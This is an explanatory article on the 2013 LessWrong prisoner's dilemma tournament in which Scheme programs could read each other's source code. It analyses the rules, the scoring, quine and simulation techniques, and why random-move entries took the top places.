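# The 2013 LessWrong prisoner's dilemma tournament with visible source code

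## The contest, its rules and its payoffs

In June and July 2013, Alex Mennen, a member of the online forum LessWrong, ran a prisoner's dilemma tournament between computer programs that could read each other's source code. The forum is mostly about rationality, decision theory and artificial intelligence, and some members were then trying to work out when one program can safely cooperate with another whose code it knows. Mennen received 21 programs. Each played one game against every other program, with the opponent's complete code as its input. Margaret Sy won with 39 points (Mennen 2013, *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*). Her program and the next two in the ranking ignored the opponent's code and moved at random.

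### The prisoner's dilemma between programs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* labels the four payoffs T, R, P and S. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T, two cooperators get R each, two defectors get P each, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. In Mennen's tournament, T, R, P and S were 3, 2, 1 and 0.

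If the opponent cooperates, defecting earns 3 points and cooperating earns 2. If the opponent defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting earns one point more either way, so game theorists say it dominates cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that players need to know only their own payoffs to see this. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 2. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. In a "one-shot" game, where the players meet only once, neither can reward or punish the other later.

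The argument for defecting assumes that the opponent's move will be the same whichever option the player chooses. This assumption holds in the ordinary one-shot game, where the opponent has nothing to react to, but it fails when the players are programs that receive each other's code. An opponent's program may defect against code that defects and cooperate with code that cooperates, so writing a different program may change the opponent's move.

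One commenter on Mennen's announcement had tested this difference with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A reliable predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box and leave a second, smaller prize behind. Some people take both, by the same dominance reasoning that recommends defection. The commenter asked a few of them what program they would write to make the choice if the predictor would read the program before filling the closed box. They said they would write one that took only the closed box.

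Computer scientists study such games using Moshe Tennenholtz's concept of program equilibrium, a pair of programs where neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium. So do two copies of a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Each copy earns 2 points, and a player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable in a game played only once. But two versions of this program that differ only in their variable names would defect against each other. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) looked for programs that cooperate without needing identical code. They treat full access to the code as the limiting case of the knowledge that real agents usually have about each other from outside the game.

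In another discussion of such games, a LessWrong reader objected that a game with visible source code is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because somebody has to guarantee that the code a player reads is the code that will run, and two real prisoners have no such referee. The objection is correct as a matter of definition. It matters little for the tournament, where Mennen was the referee, but it limits how far the results apply to players who have to take each other's word for what their code is.

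### The tournament of 2011

LessWrong had already held a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament, modelled on the ones Robert Axelrod had made famous. In *Prisoner’s Dilemma as a Game Theory Laboratory*, the forum member prase (2011) invited readers to submit strategies for matches of 100 turns. On each turn, each player got 4 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 7 and the other got 0. A strategy could use every earlier turn of its current match, but it could not read its opponent's code or detect whether the opponent was a copy of itself.

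Readers sent in 21 distinct strategies, the same number as in 2013, and prase added one that moved at random. The winner mostly repeated the opponent's previous move, but it defected permanently once an opponent crossed a set limit, and it always defected on the last two turns. The two strategies that never lost a match, one of which always defected, finished at the bottom because opponents stopped cooperating with them, leaving them with 1 point a turn for the rest of the match. The random strategy beat only three others. In a match of 100 turns, a strategy can learn from its opponent's moves and retaliate, which is impossible in a single game, where the only evidence is the opponent's code.

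In the comments on the 2011 results, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, proposed a version with visible source code. Each program would get 10,000 instructions per turn, and both players would score zero if either ran out. He also wanted a special function for simulating an opponent. If the simulated opponent tried to run a simulation of its own, the outer program could either run that inner simulation faithfully or supply its answer. A program could then find out what its opponent would do if the program itself cooperated, and two programs could simulate each other without looping forever. Another member, darius, soon wrote a small working version in a restricted language.

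Mennen kept the rule that programs could read each other's source code but left out the special function. Entrants wrote in an ordinary programming language and had to find their own ways to handle the circularity of two programs analysing each other.

### The rules of 2013

Mennen set the deadline at noon Pacific time on 5 July. Each entry was a single function in Scheme, a language of the Lisp family, that took its opponent's source code as input and returned the symbol C or D. Each of the 21 programs played every other program once, making 20 games per program and 210 in all. A game consisted of two separate runs, one for each program, so a program could only predict its opponent's move, not see it.

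The programs ran in Racket, a version of Scheme, and Mennen stopped any run after ten seconds. One commenter put that limit at around ten billion instructions, a million times what Yudkowsky had proposed for a turn. Programs could draw random numbers, read the clock and start threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side. A program could simulate its opponent in one thread, watch the time in another, and kill the simulation if it ran too long. Otherwise, simulating an opponent that never finished would have kept the program itself from finishing.

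Entrants could not import libraries, and their programs could not open files. After somebody pointed out that a program could still use the network to fetch more code or use a faster computer, Mennen banned all input and output. Some commenters wanted stricter limits, such as a small language made for the contest or only functions without side effects, so that a program could more easily determine what its opponent's code did. Others disliked Scheme and thought that Java or Python would draw more people.

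Scheme suits this game unusually well. A Scheme program is a list of symbols and smaller lists, so the language's ordinary tools for taking lists apart work directly on programs. An entrant who wanted to analyse Python code would have had to understand a much bigger language, although, as one critic pointed out, Python has a parser in its standard library.

Nobody could contribute to more than one entry. Otherwise, one person could have flooded the tournament with copies of a program that recognised itself and defected against everybody else. Entrants also could not copy each other's code, but Mennen allowed them to describe their programs and encouraged them to publicly discuss how to reach mutual cooperation. LessWrong member VincentYu offered a prize of 0.5 bitcoin, then worth about 50 dollars.

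### Running the opponent's code with eval

A program can examine its opponent's code as text, or it can run it. Running it takes much less work, because Scheme has a built-in function for the purpose, eval. Mennen's announcement included a sample entry that uses it:

```scheme
(lambda (x)
  (if (eq? ((eval x) '(lambda (y) 'C)) 'C)
      'C
      'D))
```

The word lambda begins a function, and x is its input, the opponent's code. A quotation mark makes Scheme treat the expression that follows as data instead of evaluating it. The expression after the first quotation mark is the code of a CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates because it ignores its input y and returns C. The expression (eval x) turns the opponent's code into a working function, and the parentheses around it apply that function to the CooperateBot's code. The result is the move the opponent would make against the CooperateBot.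 The sample entry returns C if that move is C, and D otherwise.

A JusticeBot simulates its opponent playing against a CooperateBot, and cooperates if and only if the opponent cooperates in that simulation. A DefectBot always defects, so the JusticeBot defects too and both get 1 point. Against another JusticeBot, the simulated copy runs its own test of the CooperateBot, which cooperates, so the copy cooperates and the two JusticeBots cooperate with each other. The simulations end because the innermost opponent is always a CooperateBot, which runs no simulations.

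A program can exploit the JusticeBot by cooperating with CooperateBot and defecting against everyone else. The JusticeBot will then cooperate with it while it defects. The program only has to recognise one particular CooperateBot, because the sample JusticeBot tests all its opponents with the same one, whose short source code was published in the announcement.

In Racket, a plain call to eval worked when a user typed it into the interpreter, but in a saved file it had access to almost no definitions, not even the one for the plus sign. Mennen told entrants to assume that eval would work properly.

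### Handing over one's own code with a quine

The sample entry predicts how an opponent would treat a CooperateBot. Most entrants would rather know how the opponent would treat their own program, and simulating that game requires passing their program's code to the simulated opponent. Mennen gave each program only its opponent's code, and the ban on files kept a program from looking up its own. To run the simulation, a program therefore had to be a quine, meaning that it could generate its own source code.

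At first sight this looks impossible, since a program that contained its whole text would have to contain that text inside the text, and so on without end. The way round it is to store a piece of code once, as data, and use it twice. Here is a short quine in Scheme:

```scheme
((lambda (s) (list s (list 'quote s)))
 '(lambda (s) (list s (list 'quote s))))
```

The first line holds a function, and the second holds the same function as data. When the program runs, the function receives the data as s and makes a list containing s and then s with a quotation mark in front, which is identical to the program above.

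The same device fits inside a tournament entry:

```scheme
(lambda (x)
  ((lambda (s)
     ((eval x)
      (list 'lambda '(x) (list s (list 'quote s)))))
   '(lambda (s)
      ((eval x)
       (list 'lambda '(x) (list s (list 'quote s)))))))
```

The part that begins with `list` rebuilds the code of the whole program. The program runs the opponent on that code and returns the same move, so it cooperates with an opponent that cooperates with it and defects against one that defects. This works as intended against CooperateBot and DefectBot, but when the program plays a copy of itself, the first copy runs the second, which runs the first again, until the ten seconds run out and both fail. Entrants who wanted to copy a predicted move had to make each simulated copy slightly different from the one running it, or have the program stop simulating at random.

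One commenter asked why Mennen did not pass each program its own code as a second input, so that entrants would not need to write quines. Mennen was willing to consider it, but another commenter objected that the second input could help a program detect when an opponent was testing it. Suppose an entrant suspects that some opponent cooperates only with exact copies of itself. The entrant's program can test this by wrapping the opponent's code in two different ways that change its text but not its behaviour, then playing the two versions against each other. If they defect, the opponent probably recognises itself by its text. With its own code as a second input, a disguised program could check that input for a signature, detect the alteration, and cooperate during the test. A third member answered that an entrant could build much the same check into a quine, so the two rules differed less than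 they seemed to. Mennen would change the rule only if somebody showed that tampering was not a problem, and the tournament kept the quines.

### The payoffs and "Other"

A program could crash, run out of time, or return an answer that was neither C nor D. Mennen counted all these results as "Other", even when a program returned the word "Cooperate" instead of C. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the score of the program on the left and the second is the score of the program along the top.

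| | C | D | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Other** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

A program that failed scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent scored as if the program had defected. Mennen chose this rule so that entrants would have no reason to submit a failing program or to trick an opponent into failing. The payoffs fully meet the first aim, because failing ("Other" in the table) earns one point less than defecting (D) in every column.

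A program scores the same against an opponent that fails as against one that defects, and two points less than against one that cooperates. But the entrants were competing for first place, so they could benefit from a rival's lost point. As a commenter pointed out, a defector whose opponent fails wins the game 1 to 0, whereas mutual defection would have left it at 1 to 1. Mennen expected the effect to be small if many people entered. Mennen also argued that a program that examined its opponent closely enough to be made to fail was probably written to find a way to cooperate, and that cooperation would earn more points. That argument doesn't apply to an opponent that would have defected anyway. At least one entrant saw this and built a delay into a program to gain an occasional point over a rival.

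The alternatives had faults too. Yudkowsky proposed that both players score zero whenever one ran out of time. Running out of time would then have hurt a defecting opponent more than defecting did, so a program could have threatened to do it. Under Mennen's payoffs, the opponent loses the same amount whether a program fails or defects, and has no reason to react differently. Another commenter wanted to count everything except C as a defection, which would have kept the game to its usual two moves, but a program that crashed would then have scored as well as one that defected on purpose.

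### What a score counts

All nine cells of the table follow from one formula. In each game a program starts with 1 point, gains 2 if its opponent cooperates, and loses 1 if its own result is C or "Other". A defector facing a cooperator gets 1 + 2 = 3, for example, and a cooperator facing a defector gets 1 − 1 = 0. Over 20 games this adds up to:

score = 20 + 2 × (opponents who cooperated with you) − (your own results of C or "Other")

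The published scores fit the formula. Three entries cooperated in every game, so their last term is 20, which cancels the first. Their scores must then be twice the number of opponents who cooperated, and therefore even. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists them at 24, 28 and 26, which means 12, 14 and 13 opponents cooperated. The formula also agrees with a commenter's remark there that a DefectBot beats a coin-flipping program by 4 to 1, since the DefectBot averages 2 points a game and the coin-flipper half a point.

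Cooperating lowers a program's score by 1 point whatever the opponent does, and an opponent's cooperation raises it by 2. If an opponent cooperates with a cooperating program with probability q₁ and with a defecting program with probability q₀, then in a single game cooperating scores 2q₁ on average and defecting scores 1 + 2q₀. Cooperating is therefore better when q₁ − q₀ is greater than 1/2. If the opponent's move does not depend on the program it faces, q₁ and q₀ are equal, and defecting scores 1 point more.

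One forum member planned to build a program around this threshold but did not finish it in time. The program was to estimate the probability that its own output affected the opponent's move and cooperate if the estimate reached 1/2. The member noted that a single threshold exists only because of the 2013 payoffs. With the 2011 payoffs, cooperating would earn 4q₁ and defecting 1 + 6q₀, so the influence needed to make cooperating worthwhile would depend on how likely the opponent was to cooperate anyway. The program that came third in the 2011 round-robin made this comparison, using frequencies from earlier turns instead of the probabilities.

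If all 21 programs had cooperated in every game of 2013, each would have scored 20 + 40 − 20 = 40, compared with 20 if all had defected. A lone defector among cooperators would have scored 60 and left the others with 38. Sy's winning score was 39, one point less than every entrant would have had under universal cooperation, and the average score was 29.4. The 21 scores add up to 617, compared with 420 under universal defection. By the formula, the difference of 197 is the number of times programs cooperated minus the number of times they failed, out of 420 runs.

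## The random programs that took the first three places

The 21 scores ranged from 20 to 39. The table below lists them in the order of the original run. Some people entered under their own name and others under their program's, so "CooperateBot" is one particular entry. Sean Nolan and oaz submitted programs identical to it. The two columns on the right come from selbram, an entrant who ran the same programs through 100 more round-robins after Mennen posted the results.

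| Entry | Original score | Original rank | Mean of 100 repeat runs | Rank by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 1 | 34.95 | 3 |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 2 | 32.03 | 7 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 3 | 32.48 | 6 |
| itaibn | 34 | 4= | 28.42 | 12 |
| selbram | 34 | 4= | 36.15 | 2 |
| BloodyShrimp | 34 | 4= | 34.37 | 4 |
| So8res, NateBot | 33 | 7= | 32.93 | 5 |
| Quinn | 33 | 7= | 37.08 | 1 |
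| caa | 32 | 9 | 31.06 | 8 |
| Devin Bayer | 30 | 10 | 28.75 | 10 |
| Sean Nolan | 28 | 11 | 26.06 | 18 |
| Watson Ladd | 27 | 12= | 28.53 | 11 |
| Billy, Mimic-- | 27 | 12= | 29.62 | 9 |
| oaz | 26 | 14 | 26.10 | 17 |
| Alexei | 25 | 15= | 27.21 | 13 |
| LEmma | 25 | 15= | 25.14 | 19 |
| nshepperd | 25 | 15= | 26.55 | 14 |
| skepsci | 24 | 18= | 24.94 | 20 |
| CooperateBot | 24 | 18= | 26.12 | 16 |
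| HonoreDB | 23 | 20 | 26.43 | 15 |
| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | 20 | 21 | 24.24 | 21 |

The mean scores from the repeat runs add up to 619 and the original scores to 617, so the original run had about the usual amount of cooperation overall. But individual entrants did much better or worse in it than usual.

### How Sy's program reached 39 points

Sy's program defected about 80% of the time and cooperated the rest of the time, whoever it faced. The programs from rpglover64 and THE BLACK KNIGHT cooperated half the time. A program with Sy's odds fits on one line:

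```scheme
(lambda (x) (if (< (random 10) 2) 'C 'D))
```

`(random 10)` returns a whole number from 0 to 9, and the program cooperates if that number is 0 or 1. The program never uses its input, x.

One commenter on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* found from the chart of outcomes that Sy's program had cooperated in only one of its 20 games, the one against selbram. It scored nothing in that game, because selbram's program always defected. Its total of 39 points therefore means that it defected against ten opponents that cooperated, for 3 points each, and that both programs defected in the other nine games, for 1 point each.

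A program that cooperates 20% of the time does so in four games out of 20 on average, and it cooperates once or not at all in only about 7% of tournaments. Sy's program averaged 34.95 points in the repeat runs, which implies about 9.5 cooperating opponents if it cooperated four times itself. Its winning score was 4 points above that average. Three of those points came from defecting more often than usual, and the other came from slightly more cooperation by its opponents.

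### How much the dice were worth

Several entries used a fixed move, or fixed probabilities for each move, against almost every opponent. Comparing them separates the effect of playing randomly from the effect of defecting often. The last column of the table below comes from applying the scoring formula to the repeat means.

| Entries | How often they cooperated | Repeat mean | Opponents who cooperated, on average |
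|---|---|---|---|
| The three CooperateBots | Always | 26.1 | 13.0 |
| rpglover64, THE BLACK KNIGHT | 50% | 32.0 and 32.5 | 11.0 and 11.2 |
| Margaret Sy | 20% | 34.95 | 9.5 |
| selbram | Never | 36.15 | 8.1 |

The last row assumes that selbram's program kept defecting in the repeat runs, as it had in the original one. A program that always defected had about five fewer cooperating opponents than a CooperateBot and lost 10 points as a result, but it gained the 20 points that a CooperateBot gives up by cooperating in every game. In this field, a program that ignored its opponent therefore did better the more it defected, which is the main reason Sy's program beat the two half-random ones.

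Randomness itself raised the scores. If a half-random program had earned the average of what a CooperateBot and selbram's program earned, it would have scored 31.1, and a program with Sy's odds would have scored 34.1. The actual means were about a point higher. Part of that difference may have arisen because other programs treated selbram's long, complicated code worse than they would have treated a plain DefectBot. But some entries treated a random program better than they would have treated either a CooperateBot or a DefectBot.

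### A possible fourth random program

itaibn's entry tied for fourth place with 34 points. BloodyShrimp, whose program had the same score, described it as another random player with somewhat obfuscated code, meaning code that is deliberately hard to read. A different commenter noticed a condition in it that could only ever come out one way and did not know what it was for. A pointless condition would make sense as part of a disguise.

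The repeat mean of 28.42 is nearly 4 points below the means of the half-random programs, which is odd if itaibn's program cooperated half the time. BloodyShrimp did not mention its odds of cooperating. By the table above, a random program that cooperated about 80% of the time, the reverse of Sy's, would have averaged about 28.5. That rate also fits the original run, in which, according to one commenter, itaibn's program did not take advantage of any of the three CooperateBots. A program that cooperates 80% of the time would cooperate with all three in about half of all tournaments, compared with one in eight for a program that cooperates half the time.

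The disguise is another possible explanation. If the program did cooperate half the time, its mean implies about nine cooperating opponents, two fewer than the plainer half-random programs had. Its complicated code might have led two opponents to defect that would have cooperated with a simpler program. Finding out which explanation is right would require reading the code.

### Why simulating a random program once fails

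Many entrants simulated their opponents with eval. This works for a program that always gives the same answer to the same input. A random program may make a different move each time it runs, so simulating it shows only a move it could make in the real game.

Suppose a random program cooperates with probability p. An opponent that simulates it once and copies the result also cooperates with probability p, but the two moves are independent. Each program averages 1 + 2p − p = 1 + p points, whereas the opponent would average 1 + 2p by defecting. Copying therefore loses the opponent p points on average, which is half a point against a program that cooperates half the time and a fifth of a point against Sy's. The first program cooperates in the simulation and then defects in the real run in 25% of games, and Sy's does so in 16%.

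More elaborate tests have the same weakness. selbram explained that a random program may cooperate and defect in the sequence that makes it look worth cooperating with, and then defect in the actual game. A test that requires cooperation in one simulation and defection in another rejects every CooperateBot and every DefectBot, but a random program that cooperates with probability p passes it with probability p(1 − p).

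HonoreDB's entry shows how this can favour random programs over those that always cooperate or always defect. As HonoreDB described it, the program simulated its opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot. If the opponent cooperated both times, the program treated it as exploitable and defected. Otherwise it simulated the opponent again and copied the move. It would therefore defect against a CooperateBot, which cooperates in both simulations, and against a DefectBot, whose defection it copies. A half-random program has a 3/4 chance of defecting at least once in the first two simulations and then a 1/2 chance of cooperating in the next, so HonoreDB's program should cooperate with it 3/8 of the time. For Sy's program the figure is about 19%.

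Some programs cooperated with Sy's program without mispredicting its move. The three CooperateBots cooperated with everybody. Another commenter checked the entries that had cooperated with selbram's defecting program (seven, going by the scoring formula) and found that five would always have cooperated with a DefectBot. One of the five, SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot, searched the opponent's code for the words "quine", "eval" and "thread". It cooperated with a DefectBot because it found none of them, and a short random program doesn't need those words either.

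### How to detect a random program

An entrant could have detected these programs by running them several times on the same input. If the answers differ, the opponent's move does not depend only on its input. A program that cooperates or defects with equal probability gives the same answer in all of n simulations with probability 2/2ⁿ, which is 1/2 for two simulations, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten. Sy's program is harder to detect because it usually defects. Five simulations of it all agree about a third of the time, and at least 14 are needed to bring the probability of agreement below 5%.

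Mistaking Sy's program for a DefectBot is harmless because the right response to both is to defect. The only harmful mistake is to take a random program for one that reliably cooperates. A program that cooperates only if its opponent cooperated in all five simulations will cooperate with an opponent that cooperates half the time once in 32 games, and with Sy's program once in 3,125.

One commenter, who identified themselves as THE BLACK KNIGHT's author, wondered how so many programs could do worse than random and suggested a looser version of this test: simulate the opponent about ten times, follow the majority, and treat a close split as a sign of randomness. If splits of 6–4 or closer counted as close, a half-random program would look random about two thirds of the time. In 17% of games, it would cooperate in at least seven of the ten simulations and so win cooperation. Requiring ten identical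 answers would be much safer.

The test takes almost no time against a random program, which returns its move at once. It is harder to run against slow opponents. Ten simulations run one after another have to average less than a second each to fit within Mennen's time limit, and Quinn's program, for example, waited nine seconds before most of its defections. An entrant could stop a slow simulation with a timer, but would then have to decide how to interpret the unfinished run.

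The amount of computation can grow exponentially when opponents run simulations themselves. Some designs for copying programs avoided endless simulation by cooperating outright with a small probability ε. If each program simulates the other once, the chain stops after about 1/ε steps. But if one of them simulates the other n times, each of those simulations runs the first program again with probability 1 − ε, so every run of the first program leads on average to n(1 − ε) more runs of itself. If this number is greater than 1, the simulations multiply and may never finish. With n = 10 and ε = 0.01, there are nearly a million runs at the sixth level.

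An entrant can avoid this by choosing what the simulated opponent plays against. If it plays a CooperateBot, the chain of simulations stops there, and ten simulations take about ten times as much computation as one. A program like Sy's plays randomly against everything, so the choice of test opponent doesn't affect it, and disguising a program's code doesn't stop it from being run. To pass the test on purpose, a random program would have to look at its opponent's code to recognise when it was facing the test opponent.

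A simpler method is to search the opponent's code for the word "random" and defect if it appears. The commenter who suggested this saw that others could exploit it. It would also have meant defecting against programs that used randomness for other reasons, such as selbram's, which called the random function to produce a 1-in-100 chance, or a copying program that drew a random number to end its simulations.

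Few entrants used such a test. One commenter said they would have worked out how to do it with a loop if they had expected so much randomness, but found loops in Lisp too much trouble. Another also regretted not planning for it. selbram wrote that a few programs did get around the problem but still failed to beat the random ones, because there was less for them to exploit among these particular entrants.

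A program that copies one simulation loses p points to each random opponent. Its total loss to the four random entries is just under 2 points, assuming itaibn's cooperates between 50% and 80% of the time. Detecting all four would have raised a program that averaged 33 points to about Sy's average, but not to her winning score of 39.

### What a single run can show

The three identical CooperateBots originally scored 24, 28 and 26. Their scores differed only because some opponents did not treat them alike. In the repeat runs they averaged 26.12, 26.06 and 26.10.

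The spread in the original run is about what the random entries alone would produce. An opponent that cooperates with probability q adds 4q(1 − q) to the variance of a program's score, because its cooperation is worth 2 points. An opponent that cooperates with probability 1/2 adds 1, and one with Sy's odds adds 0.64. The four random entries together add between 3.3 and 3.6, which gives a standard deviation of just under 2 points. The standard deviation of the three scores is exactly 2, although three scores are too few for a precise check.

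A half-random player's score varies more, because its own moves vary too. Choosing between cooperation and defection makes a one-point difference to its score on each of its 20 moves, which adds 20 × 1/4 = 5 to the variance. The other three random entries add about 2.5. The remaining variance depends on how many opponents decide by simulating it. The standard deviation is about 2.7 points if none do, and about 4.2 if ten do and each is as likely to cooperate as to defect. A half-random program with a mean of 32 could therefore easily score 28 or 36, which in the original run was the difference between eleventh place and third.

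On this estimate, chance could easily produce the 2-point difference between rpglover64 and THE BLACK KNIGHT even if they were copies of the same program. The 1-point difference between Sy and rpglover64 is no evidence about which had the better program. A single run can still separate the extremes. Sy's repeat mean is almost 11 points higher than SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot's, and luck will rarely make up a difference that large.

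Averaging over 100 runs makes the standard deviation ten times smaller, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.3 to 0.4 points in the mean of each half-random program. The difference of 0.45 between the two is consistent with that uncertainty. Quinn's lead over selbram and selbram's lead over Sy are each about a point and are probably real. Sy's lead of 0.58 over BloodyShrimp is less certain. Although Quinn is 2 points ahead of Sy on average, Sy would finish above Quinn in roughly a quarter to a third of single runs.

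The random entries had been lucky in July. Across the repeat runs, the programs by rpglover64, itaibn, Sy and THE BLACK KNIGHT averaged between 3.5 and 6 points below their original scores. None of the other 17 programs dropped by as much as 2. A ranking based on one run tends to put programs that scored above their own average at the top, and programs with widely varying scores can exceed their average by the most.

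selbram reported that repeating the tournament 100 times took a day. Each round-robin has 420 program runs, so each run took about two seconds on average, though a program like Sy's needs almost no time. Many programs waited or checked the clock, so differences in computer speed could also explain some of the changes between the original and repeat scores. Computer speed doesn't affect the simplest entries' own moves, but it can affect the opponents that simulate them.

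Some entrants may have chosen randomness because there was only one run and one winner. The LessWrong member solipsist pointed out that, with few trials, the programs with the most variable scores tend to take the top places from those with the highest averages. BloodyShrimp thought this was probably a large part of the motive for submitting a random program. Since only first place counted, a very low score was no worse for an entrant than any other losing score. A half-random program has a lower average score in exchange for this extra variability. Sy's odds were a better compromise, since they kept about two thirds of the variance that a fair coin adds and raised the mean by more than 2 points.

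### Whether random programs would win again

In the comments on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the forum member Zvi Mowshowitz said he expected the random programs to be "utterly destroyed" in a rerun, because it is quick and easy to check for them and defect. He thought that in a contest of many generations, where only successful programs survived, a single program that defected against random opponents would win unless it died out early.

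Mowshowitz blamed the result on what entrants had prepared for. In his view, most people found the problem too hard and sent in something very simple. Those who made a serious attempt assumed that others had too, and tried to outwit complicated opponents. He thought anyone could have won easily by defecting against programs that did not look at their opponent's code and doing something hard to exploit, probably a little random, against the rest.

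BloodyShrimp agreed with most of this, but thought the serious entrants had expected some simple programs, only fewer than there were. In some cases, a trick meant for complicated programs necessarily kept an entry from taking full advantage of simple ones. BloodyShrimp also doubted that programming errors had done much damage outside nshepperd's entry, which crashed whenever it simulated a program that used eval. Another commenter noted that a program could finish ahead of the few random ones without beating them individually, by doing well against the other programs.

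The scoring formula can be used to estimate how many points the random programs would lose in a rerun. If an opponent that copied a single simulation added a reliable test for randomness, it would gain p points against each random program, and the random program would lose 2p. If ten opponents did this, each half-random program would lose about 10 points and end up with 22, below every mean in the repeat runs. That result fits Mowshowitz's forecast well. Random programs that defect more would lose less, because the copying opponents already cooperate with them less often. Sy's program, which is one of these, would lose only about 4 points and still have about 31.

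Over many generations, Sy's program would also lose points because the three CooperateBots, which finished between sixteenth and eighteenth in the repeat runs, would probably disappear early. Each CooperateBot gave an average of 2.8 points to a program that defected 80% of the time, as Sy's did, and 2 points to a program that cooperated with it. Without all three, Sy's program would lose 2.4 points relative to programs that cooperated with them.

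Mowshowitz's claim is that one program built to defect against random opponents would be enough to win. This is harder to accept, because selbram entered such a program in 2013. It was designed to defect against random programs, CooperateBots and anything else that did not meaningfully simulate its opponent. It tied for fourth in the original run and came second on average in the repeat runs, ahead of all the random programs but behind Quinn's. selbram also meant it to cooperate with programs that copied its moves, and had expected it to meet many more of them.

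## Five programs that played nearly the same move against everyone

Quinn's and selbram's programs earned the two highest averages in the repeat runs by defecting almost all the time. In the original run, Quinn's cooperated only with the three CooperateBots, which cooperated with everyone, and selbram's cooperated with no one. Four of the five programs behaved as planned, but selbram had meant to cooperate with some opponents.

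### Quinn's nine-second wait

Quinn's program returned C against a CooperateBot. Against any other program, it paused for nine seconds and then returned D, one second before Mennen's time limit.

The pause could make an opponent run out of time if it simulated Quinn's code to predict the code's move. One simulation took nine of the opponent's ten seconds. Two in a row needed 18, so the opponent timed out and lost the point it could have earned by defecting.

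In the comments on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, Quinn explained that any opponent thorough enough to simulate the program twice would see that it defected, and would defect in return. Quinn could get only 1 point from such a game, but the pause might take a point away from a rival. Opponents that tested the program against a CooperateBot got their answer at once, because the program paused only before defecting. Quinn wanted those opponents to finish, since the program was meant to win their cooperation and then defect against them.

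HonoreDB's program ran into the pause because it began by simulating every opponent twice. Quinn later wondered whether the pause had been a mistake, but it probably didn't lose Quinn any points. HonoreDB's program had cooperated with selbram's, which defected against everybody, so with more time it might have cooperated with Quinn's too, which would have given Quinn 2 more points. However, it finished by copying its opponent's move from a last simulation, and Quinn's program would have defected in that simulation.

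The pause probably gained Quinn very little as well. The four longest entries, by selbram, BloodyShrimp, nshepperd and So8res, all used threads, which let them stop a slow simulation and still return a move. Random programs never simulated their opponents. The pause was unlikely to catch any of Quinn's four closest rivals in the repeat runs (selbram, Sy, BloodyShrimp and So8res). It did catch HonoreDB's program, but that program came fifteenth on average. The clearest effect of the pause was to lengthen the runs on selbram's computer. Quinn's program slept for 17 × 9 = 153 seconds in each round-robin, or more than four hours over 100 repeats.

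Quinn also tried to use the pause to detect simulations. Quinn had heard at a LessWrong meetup that entrants might delete the sleep commands from an opponent's code before running it. The program therefore included a time check that could succeed only if the pause had been deleted, in which case the program could return a misleading answer. Nobody deleted the pauses, so the check had no effect.

Two other forum members had considered more extreme delays. One thought of a "Hawkbot" that would wait 9.999 seconds before defecting, so that even a single simulation of it would run out of time. This member had misread the payoffs because, as BloodyShrimp pointed out, a program can get at most 1 point from an opponent that fails to play. The other considered looping forever whenever the opponent's code was short, reasoning that such code was probably a test program inside a simulation. But real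 CooperateBots and simple random programs are short too, and looping forever against them would have scored one point less than defecting.

### The copying program that never cooperated

selbram's entry was a MimicBot, a program that simulates its opponent against a version of itself and copies the result. selbram added the condition that the opponent had to be a proper quine, which ruled out CooperateBots and random programs. selbram hoped to cooperate with other MimicBots, but in July the program defected in all 20 games.

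HonoreDB suggested a possible explanation. The first copy that a handwritten quine generates often behaves like the original but has slightly different text. That copy then generates exact copies of itself. If selbram's program required an exact copy, it would reject the file an entrant submitted but accept the copy that file generated.

This would explain why HonoreDB's program cooperated with selbram's and got defection in return. HonoreDB's program simulated selbram's program playing against a generated copy of HonoreDB's code. The copy could reproduce itself exactly, so selbram's program cooperated in the simulation, and HonoreDB's program copied that move. In the real game, selbram's program received the original file and defected because the file failed the check. HonoreDB thought this "pretty ingenious". selbram confirmed that the program checked for proper quining, but said the main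 purpose was to defect against programs that did not meaningfully simulate their opponents.

An exact check would also have excluded many of the programs selbram hoped to cooperate with. A MimicBot that counts down its levels of simulation puts a different number into each copy, so it never reproduces its own text exactly. selbram's program made a 1-in-100 random draw, presumably to end the chain of simulations, and a program that stops at random can use the same text at every level. The check would have accepted another MimicBot of this design only if its submitted file exactly matched its generated copies.

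Seven opponents cooperated with selbram's program in the original run. According to a commenter who checked them, it had tricked only HonoreDB's. Five of the seven, including the three CooperateBots and SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot, would have cooperated with any DefectBot, although SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot cooperated in this case because it found the word "quine" in selbram's code.

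The repeat runs support the idea that HonoreDB's program cooperated for a systematic reason. In those runs, an average of 8.1 opponents cooperated with selbram's program. The five unconditional cooperators and the four random programs account for between 6.7 and 7 of them. If HonoreDB's program also cooperated every time, the total would be between 7.7 and 8, close to the observed average.

Nobody entered a plain DefectBot, but the same calculation suggests that it would have averaged about 34 points, with 6.7 to 7 opponents cooperating. That would have been enough for fifth place in the repeat runs, and its shorter code, a single line of Scheme, might have earned it a little more. selbram's simulations and quine check therefore added at most about 2 points to what DefectBot would have scored.

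### Why people entered CooperateBots

The three CooperateBots only returned C. One reader of the code thought they ran a simulation first, perhaps to look complicated, but BloodyShrimp explained that the part in question was just the function's list of inputs.

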